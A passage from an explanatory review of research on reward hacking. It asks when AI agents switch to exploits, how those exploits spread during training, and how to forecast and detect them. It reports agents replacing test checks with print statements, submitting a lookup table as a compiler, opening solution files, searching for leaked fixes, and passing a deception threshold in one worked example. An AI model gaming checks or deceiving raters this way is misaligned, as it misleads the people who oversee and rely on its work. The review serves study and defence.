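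*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against using these curves to describe any single task. When some tasks are hard and others easy, most failures on the hard ones come early. The remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant on every task. s⁸ may therefore still be about right for a particular exploit.

### When cheating starts to pay

An agent may be able to carry out an exploit and still do better by working honestly. Suppose honest work on the bug earns an average reward of 0.8, while the exploit earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks the strategy with the higher average reward will work honestly until q passes 0.8, which happens when s reaches about 0.973, and then switch to the exploit. Between s = 0.97 and s = 0.98, q rises only from 78% to 85%, but the agent goes from never using the exploit to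 always using it.

In general, if honest work earns h, a successful exploit earns w and a failed one earns f, an agent of this kind switches when

$$q > \frac{h-f}{w-f}$$

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the study by Pan and colleagues, gives a similar example in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. Human raters score a good honest answer 6 out of 7, an undetected deceptive answer 6.5, and a detected one 1. Deception then earns a higher average score than honesty only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. A system would therefore go from never trying to deceive to always trying as its success rate rose from 90% to 92%.

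This is a problem for the gradualist reply that clumsy cheating will come first. An agent that switches to exploits only at an 80% or 91% success rate skips most of the clumsy phase, because its first exploits usually work. Punishing failed exploits delays the cheating, but it also means the agent is more skilled when it starts. If the coding agent loses 1 for a failed exploit instead of getting nothing, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%.

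The switch is less abrupt if tasks differ. Steinhardt notes that success rates vary between inputs, so a system would start by deceiving only where it is most likely to succeed. Rewards for honest work also vary. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exploit would yield more reward than honest work on a share q of the tasks, and the agent's use of it would rise as smoothly as q.

Agents that choose probabilistically also switch more gradually. A common rule makes the chance of choosing the exploit

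$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-0.8)/\tau}}$$

where a larger τ (the "temperature") means more random choices.

| s | q | Always picks the better strategy | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% | 0% | under 0.001% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0% | 0.06% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0% | 6% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 100% | 92% | 65% |

With τ = 0.2, a developer would see the exploit in a few dozen attempts at s = 0.9, well before it becomes worthwhile. With τ = 0.05, they would need well over a thousand attempts. A lower τ means the agent pursues reward more consistently, so its behaviour gives less warning.

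This jump would appear under any metric, because near the threshold the agent really does switch from fixing bugs to faking the results, and the quality of the software falls. But q rises smoothly beforehand, and a developer who knew about the exploit could track q by telling the agent to attempt the exploit in a practice environment.

Such a test might even give more than a year's warning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks agents can complete with 50% reliability doubled about every 207 days. If the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability are four to six times shorter, agents would take about 14 to 18 months at that pace to go from 50% to 80% reliability on a given task. Faster progress would shorten that interval proportionally. The estimate comes from ordinary software tasks, and exploits may not follow the same trend.

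### Training that multiplies its own successes

Reinforcement learning compares strategies for a language model, which doesn't normally calculate the average reward of each one. Training makes whatever scored well more common, so an exploit can spread even when the model's skill at it doesn't change.

The simplest description is the replicator equation, which biologists use for natural selection. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a strategy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. If x is the share of attempts that use the exploit, and the exploit always earns Δ more than honest work, then

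$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Delta\,x(1-x), \qquad \ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} + \Delta\,t$$

where x₀ is the starting share. The quantity on the left of the second equation is the log-odds of using the exploit, and it rises in a straight line. Suppose that the agent starts by using the exploit in 0.1% of attempts and that the odds grow tenfold every hundred updates:

| Updates | Share of attempts using the exploit | Odds (exploit to honest) |
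|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 to 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 to 100 |
| 200 | 9% | 1 to 10 |
| 300 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 500 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

On an ordinary graph, the exploit rate seems flat for nearly 200 updates and then jumps. Changing the metric doesn't remove this jump, because the agent does go from cheating in 9% of attempts to cheating in 91% soon afterwards. But a developer who measured the first two rows could predict the others by plotting the log-odds. Measuring a rate of 0.1% means finding a few cases among several thousand attempts, which is feasible if someone can recognise them.

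If x starts at zero in the equation, it stays there, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) has to assume a nonzero starting chance of success in its analysis of GRPO, a widely used training method. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning only after supervised fine-tuning had prepared it. It then hacked in up to about 96% of attempts, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned through reinforcement learning alone peaked at about 60%. The first exploits may also be accidental. When EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits, 35 of the 56 exploits it collected at one early checkpoint came with reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model wrote exploitative code without any apparent plan to do so.

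The AI company Prime Intellect tested how the initial rarity of a behavior affects how quickly a model learns it. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), it trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Updates until half the stories had it | Replicator prediction, fitted to "forgotten" |
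|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 |

The replicator equation predicts "midnight" well but is far too fast for the rarest words, partly because it leaves out chance. Each update used a batch of 128 stories, so at the starting rate "Tuesday" would appear in only about one batch in five, and the model could learn nothing about it from the others.

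How quickly an exploit spreads also depends on the form of the update. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the limit that some standard learning rules approach as their steps become very small. But *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes that an ordinary policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, weights each update by how often the model already uses a strategy. A rare exploit therefore spreads slowly at first, and one that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long to spread, whereas the replicator equation predicts only a fixed extra delay. Prime Intellect's result for "Tuesday" falls between the two predictions. A slower start gives developers more time, but it makes the eventual takeover look even more sudden.

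### Payoffs that change during training

The replicator example assumes that the exploit's advantage is constant, but in practice it depends on how well honest work is going. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models programming problems and permission to rewrite the tests. Many early attempts rewrote them but mostly failed, because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten updates, the models went back to honest work. They solved few of the problems, and from about update 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

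Tampering faded after update 10 but later returned, so a developer who saw only the fade could easily have concluded that training had eliminated it. This pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one model kept working honestly and the other still went back to tampering. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, tampering returned sooner. This fits the switching formula, in which a lower honest reward h lowers the success rate at which cheating yields more reward than honest work.

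Prime Intellect found that the reward for honest work can also lose its influence on training when the work becomes too easy. Once every response gets the same score for following instructions, only the hidden reward distinguishes one response from another. In another experiment, the model could earn both a reward for following instructions and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half the responses after 38 updates when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 to 77 when it could still improve. Prime Intellect then banned the letter "v", which should have discouraged "silver". The model used the word more often, apparently because the ban made it harder to raise the score for following instructions.

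An exploit can spread even without an advantage over correct work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse an automatic checker that gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong answers that it fails to catch. With equal payoffs, the replicator equation would leave the ratio between the two unchanged. But a language model's answers share parameters, so making one kind more likely affects the others. If a is the share of all answers that the checker accepts and x is the share of those that are wrong, Moya and colleagues show that

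$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = a(1-a)\left[\ell + x\,d^{2}\right]$$

Here ℓ measures whether learning to give correct answers also makes the uncaught wrong ones more likely, and it can be negative. The distance d measures the difference between the parameter changes that favour correct answers and those that favour uncaught wrong ones. Because x appears on the right-hand side, wrong answers help speed up their own growth, and the log-odds can curve upwards where the replicator equation gives a straight line. This growth may not last, because it slows as the checker comes to accept nearly everything, and because ℓ and d change during training.

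The starting rate of hacking alone is a poor guide to how soon hacking takes over. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer than one that hacked less to reach takeover, the point where half its attempts were hacks. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and chance all changed the timing. Yet the timing was fairly predictable. The researchers built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of hacking on each problem and estimates how success on one problem affects the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the typical takeover time in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, without training the larger model first.

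### New tools and finer actions

An exploit can also appear because the agent gains a new option. Suppose the coding agent gets each step right 95% of the time but has no tool for writing to the answer file, so its chance of completing the exploit is zero. If an engineer grants write access for some unrelated reason, the chance immediately rises to 66%, even though the model hasn't changed. Wu and Tang's experiment depended on a permission of this kind, and they stress that withholding it is usually simpler than repairing the model.

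More options also multiply the possible combinations. An agent with 10 possible actions can form 100 million eight-step sequences, and one with 12 can form 430 million. Most are useless, but developers can't inspect them all. Steinhardt illustrates a wider scope of action with a system that earns more reward when it agrees with a rater and cites an outside source. If the system can only write text, it can at worst flatter the rater or make things up. With internet access, it could post the rater's mistaken belief on a question-and-answer site under a false name, then cite the post.

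Finer control can have the same effect. Suppose a simulated car mistakenly gets a bonus whenever its acceleration is between 0.2 and 0.4. The car can't get the bonus if it can choose only multiples of 0.5, but it can choose 0.3 once multiples of 0.1 are allowed. Pan and colleagues varied how finely their traffic-control agents could set a car's acceleration while keeping model size fixed. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly the same and lowered the true reward, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen almost no change.

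The exploit was impossible before the agent had write access, so no choice of metric would make the change look gradual. Forecasts based on model size or training computation would not predict it either. However, engineers usually decide when an agent gets a new tool, so they know when to test again. They could also test the other seven steps in advance, or grant write access in an isolated copy of the system and see what the agent does with it.

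## What happened when stronger optimisers were given the same flawed objective?

An optimiser is anything that searches for high-scoring behaviour, such as an agent in training or a program that picks the best of many attempts. The most direct way to learn whether exploits arrive suddenly is to keep a flawed objective fixed, strengthen the optimiser and track its score on the true objective. Two teams published such experiments in 2022. One found sharp drops in the true score, and the other found a curve smooth enough to forecast.

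### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues trained small neural networks as agents in four simulations. The agents controlled a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, set social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic, played the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task, they defined a true reward and one or more deliberately flawed proxies. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored it on both the proxy and the true reward.

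| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks? | Sharp change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
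| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the fall came with what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively.

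The clearest example involves a car joining a highway from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stop it on the ramp because merging slows the more numerous cars already on the highway.

An invented example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose nine cars are on a three-kilometre stretch and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it doesn't, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, while the tenth is still waiting when the simulation ends after 600 seconds. Holding the car back raises the average speed from 25 to 27 metres per second, but it also raises the average commute from 120 to 150 seconds.

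In the COVID-19 case, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the overall level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but the proxy left out the political damage from imposing strict rules while hospitals still looked quiet.

In the insulin task, true reward declined without any sharp change in behaviour, as gradualists would expect. The four harmless proxies show that a stronger optimiser does not always make a flawed reward harmful. But whether a proxy was harmless depended on which capability the researchers varied. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did no damage, but longer training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. A developer who had checked only model size would have judged that proxy safe. In the COVID-19 task, more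 testing of the population gave the agent better information, which tended to lower the true reward with no clear effect on the proxy.

### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Since sharp transitions make monitoring harder, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies directly. A policy is the rule, here a network, by which an agent chooses its actions. The detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and classifies the unknown policy as acceptable or not. The baseline detectors measured how much the two policies' choices of action differed and treated a large difference as suspicious.

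The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Every baseline detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

These scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 labelled policies. With 23 policies split about evenly between good and bad, a detector that guessed at random would score between 26% and 74% in 95% of tests. The result is a reason not to rely on these detectors, but it is weak evidence about how bad they are.

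A more basic problem with comparing actions is that very similar actions can lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes two policies for the insulin task that choose very similar doses. One gives slightly less each time, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A detector that compared only the doses would find almost no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues restrained agents during training by comparing the situations that policies reach, as well as the actions they take there. This comparison also seems a promising basis for a detector.

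### Could scoring or sampling have sharpened the drops?

The sceptics' argument about all-or-nothing metrics doesn't apply directly here, because speed, commuting time and cost are continuous and have no cut-off that could make a gradual change look like a jump.

A continuous score can still exaggerate a gradual change in behaviour. Suppose cars pass the on-ramp at random, at a rate of λ per second, and the merging car waits for a gap of at least g seconds. Its expected wait is

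$$\frac{e^{\lambda g}-1-\lambda g}{\lambda}$$

If a car passes every two seconds on average, a driver who needs a four-second gap waits about 9 seconds, one who needs eight seconds waits 99 seconds, and one who needs twelve waits 13 minutes. If an agent became steadily more cautious as it grew, commuting time would therefore seem to worsen suddenly, but the trend would be visible much earlier in the smallest gap the agent accepted. This probably isn't what happened in the experiment, since the larger networks stopped the car altogether. But a sharp fall in a continuous reward doesn't by itself establish a sharp change in behaviour.

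A more serious worry is that testing too few model sizes or seeds can make a gradual change look sudden. The detection benchmark, for example, has only 10 to 23 policies per task.

Reward hacking recurred when Laidlaw and colleagues reran the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks with five seeds each. They reversed the insulin proxy so that it rewarded saving money at the expense of health. In all three tasks, agents that pursued the proxy without being held to a simple reference policy did much worse on the true reward than that policy did. In traffic, the agents blocked the on-ramp again, and their median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,300 for a model of ordinary human driving and −900 for agents trained on the true reward. These runs varied how strongly the agents were held to the reference policy, not the size of the networks, so they don't test whether the transition is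 sharp.

Ordinary traffic data would not reveal this exploit in advance. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so a designer who checked the proxy against real traffic would find a good correlation. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the data would contain almost no examples of the situation in which the correlation fails. Laidlaw and colleagues build this pattern into their definition of reward hacking, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising it produces a lower true reward than that policy achieves.

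Penalising the agents for reaching situations that were unusual under the reference policy prevented the hack. With the best settings, true reward in traffic rose to about −1,150, twice as good as the human-driving model's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, training the agent against the worst true reward consistent with its assumed correlation with the proxy. Neither method requires knowing the exploit in advance, but both need a sensible reference policy and some idea of how good the proxy is.

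### A learned reward that fails smoothly

Chatbot developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then tune the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which is a learned proxy for what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this tuning goes too far.

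Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

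$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the benefit from each unit of movement, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence has an exact value, ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

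| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

A developer who had measured only the first two rows could have predicted the peak. The gold score divided by d falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as d goes from 1 to 2, which is enough to calculate both constants and place the peak at d = 2.5. Gao and colleagues made a real forecast of this kind. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later tested up to n = 60,000.

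However, the forecast uses gold scores. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, and Gao and colleagues never found a formula that fitted the proxy score well. A developer who keeps measuring the true objective, at least on a sample, can therefore predict the decline, but the reward alone would not reveal it.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Even a small drop in β, from 0.5 to 0.4 with α = 1, raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

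The size of the language model being tuned made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from tuning, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If larger policies were better at finding loopholes, as they were in the traffic simulation, the larger model should have peaked earlier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to settle this.

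Even this study's results show a threshold in the amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily with more. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

### How the smooth curve has held up

Later work has repeatedly found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a smooth hump than for either exact equation.

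In those experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. A model trained this way in effect acts as its own reward model, so increasing its size improves the reward model along with the optimiser. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that stronger optimisers do more damage.

Separate reward models give a cleaner comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a chatbot tuned against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that larger reward models also gave better gold scores when developers repeated the cycle of collecting preferences and tuning.

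Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once the KL divergence, K, reaches about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise this limit by only about 2.3 units. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

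Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size looks less secure. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against language-model judges. With judges that reasoned in writing before choosing, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around training step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. The stronger writer therefore over-optimised in fewer steps, but it may also have moved further in each step. If so, the two could have peaked at a similar KL divergence, and the finding would still hold.

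Developers who choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of stories may choose the wrong one. In the same experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate on such a set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered without reasoning first produced writers with higher peak ratings. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 from the gold judge and then fell to 501. A test on a fixed set of stories could not have revealed this fall, because the writer's stories changed during training.

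### Small errors and single loopholes

A flawed objective can fail suddenly at a threshold or gradually as the optimiser gets stronger. One hypothesis for the difference is that a learned reward contains many small errors, which a policy can exploit by degrees, while a simulation may contain a single loophole, which a policy either uses or doesn't.

Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers. A chatbot can add unnecessary sentences one at a time, and each slightly raises the reward and slightly lowers the quality. The car on the ramp has no similar gradual exploit, because a car that hesitates and then merges still slows the traffic behind it. An agent gets the full benefit only by staying off the highway. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, order exploits in a way that roughly matches this distinction, from exaggerating surface features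 such as length and politeness to rewriting tests and tampering with logs.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives some theoretical support for this. It studies the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, and proves that the penalty works if very large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare (a "light-tailed" distribution). If they are not ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

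Suppose one answer in a million triggers a fault that gives a reward of 1,000. Raising the frequency of such answers to 1% adds 10 to the average reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08, because the other 99% of answers hardly change. On a graph of reward against KL divergence, this would look like a jump near the origin. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is consistent with the smooth curves. They warn that the errors in future sources of reward might not be light-tailed.

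If the hypothesis is right, a learned judge with a discrete flaw should also fail abruptly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to testing this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards with planted biases. In two settings, the model never exploited the bias, probably because it so rarely produced the favoured behaviour. In the others, hacking had an identifiable onset, but when it started and how fast it then grew varied widely. This looks much more like the discovery of a loophole than a steady drift. However, the experiment followed only one model size over the course of training, and a rare exploit can take off late in training for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold.

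A discrete loophole also doesn't guarantee a jump. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the best one for any reward is at a corner. If a designer gradually alters the reward, the best policy stays at the same corner for a while and then "snaps to a different endpoint". If the proxy reward stays fixed and only the pressure to optimise it increases, the policy can move gradually towards its corner, with the true reward rising at first and then falling. This fall occurred in 19.3% of the paper's experiments in small simulated worlds. Given a limit on how wrong the proxy could be, the researchers could stop optimising early enough to rule out the fall, but doing so lost between 10% and 44%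 of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

Averaging could instead explain the smooth curves, without any difference between the exploits themselves. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and if each prompt had its own discrete loophole, the average could hide the jumps, as pooling different model families can. The traffic task repeats essentially one situation, so averaging would not hide a jump there. If this explanation is right, developers could find sharp changes within a smooth curve by looking at prompts one at a time.

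Another difference is that Pan and colleagues mostly compared agents of different ability, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly applied more optimisation to one language model. Gao and colleagues' models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They single out such manipulation as a possible cause of "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper", so their smooth curves give little reason for confidence about much more capable systems.

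Researchers could separate most of these explanations by planting a single loophole in a learned reward and training policies of many sizes against it, with many seeds. If the type of flaw determines how abruptly an exploit appears, use of the loophole should rise sharply with policy size even on individual prompts, while answer length and other small exploits in the same models increase gradually. If the small exploits only look gradual because results are averaged across prompts, they should also rise abruptly when measured prompt by prompt.

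## Do more capable language models exploit flawed tests more often?

The agents in the 2022 traffic experiments were small networks built for a single simulation. In 2026, several teams tested general-purpose language models on tasks with loopholes, and their results seem to conflict. Stronger models did better on one benchmark, but skill had little connection with cheating on two others.

Part of the difficulty is that a measured rate of cheating combines capability with propensity. Let c be the share of tasks on which a model is able to use an exploit, and u how often it uses the exploit when it can. Then

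$$\text{measured rate} = c \times u$$

Greater capability tends to raise c. It could raise or lower u, because a more capable model can also solve more tasks without cheating. Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it learns to predict text, can change u without making the model larger. Most benchmarks report only the product of c and u.

### Poor engineering that looks like cheating

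Zhao and colleagues gave models 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. They used MMLU exam scores as a coarse measure of each model's strength. The average gap between scores on visible and held-out tests shrank as MMLU scores rose, almost entirely because held-out scores increased, but even the strongest models had some gap.

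When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, each feature worked alone but the features didn't share information. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping results couldn't access columns that a join had added. Weaker models wrote more programs like this. The shrinking gap is therefore mainly evidence that stronger models write better software, and only weak evidence about their tendency to cheat.

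The "compiler" that was really a lookup table is a clearer case of cheating, but the model was only partly responsible. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent kept whichever program did best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table. Such selection can preserve an exploit even if the model produces it only once.

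### Planted loopholes

Researchers usually identify cheating by reading transcripts or asking another model to judge them, and both methods can miss cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle and Sudoku and used software to record every time the agent exploited one. While playing, the agent could browse simulated files that, depending on the game, included the solution, source code with a deliberate bug, or an opponent's private instructions. In two-player games, the agent could also insert text into what the opponent saw.

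The team tested 12 models on 21 games. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and the team counted it as hacked if the agent used a loophole in any of them. Averaged over the four kinds of loophole, the share of runs hacked ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rates for individual loopholes varied widely. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs, while o3 never did.

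In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to find a file containing the solution to a Wordle game, with 30 runs per model at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the solution was. At the next, the agent had to list the files in its own folder to find it. Higher levels put the file deeper among decoys, and the last one also encrypted it. Hacking became less common as the solution became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, used the solution in every run at the easiest level and in none at the harder levels.

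That drop probably occurred because the models didn't look for the solution, since listing a folder is trivial for them and they could carry out every other step. A developer who tested only the second level would have recorded no cheating and might have credited the models with restraint. The zero is also imprecise, because 30 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The 100% may overstate the models' willingness to cheat, because the prompt pointed to the file and the rules didn't forbid opening it, which a model could reasonably have taken as permission.

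Models also need time to find loopholes. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Tests that clear a model's memory before each game would miss much of this behavior.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a hack is intentional, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Gemma 4 31B may be an example of such a weak model. It won fewer games without cheating than any other model, and it triggered planted bugs in 36% of runs but never used any other kind of loophole.

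### Skill and cheating across models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but the way the tasks were set up also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, copying answers from leftover files and altering the code that measured performance. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

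Skill was a poor predictor of exploit rates. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 used no exploits while o3 used them 11.8% of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates was 0.26. In the text games, the correlation between a model's win rate without cheating and its hack rate was 0.33, or 0.08 without Gemma. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Thaman's success rates are also an imperfect measure of skill, because a run can count as successful even if the agent used an exploit.

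None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, because the models come from different companies and differ in training data, post-training and often size. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoids comparing figures from tests with different procedures and calls the relationship between capability scores and safety "under-characterized".

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* comes closest to a comparison by size. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with a hack rate of only 8%, and the paper reports a scale threshold below which visible hacking did not develop. This supports the idea that some exploits need a minimum of capability. But the evidence comes from small models in one environment, and it doesn't show whether hacking keeps increasing above the threshold.

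### Harder work brings more cheating

Models cheat more when tasks are harder to solve honestly. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and added decoys, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase is significant on its own. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern for most models when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

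*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent coding models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, in a sealed environment that no longer contained the original fixes. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui regards this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answers, not a sign of intelligence. Because the fixes had been removed, a developer who counted only successful exploits would have recorded a rate of zero, even though the models were inclined to cheat.

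This fits the earlier formula for when cheating becomes worthwhile. It also means that capability can push the rate of cheating up or down, because a stronger model can use more loopholes but needs them less on a fixed set of tasks. Developers tend to give stronger models harder work, so the rate could fall on an old benchmark while holding steady or rising in actual use.

Cheating can also rise sharply while the model stays the same. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four steps, and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, which Thaman thinks explains the jump.

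### One model, several rates

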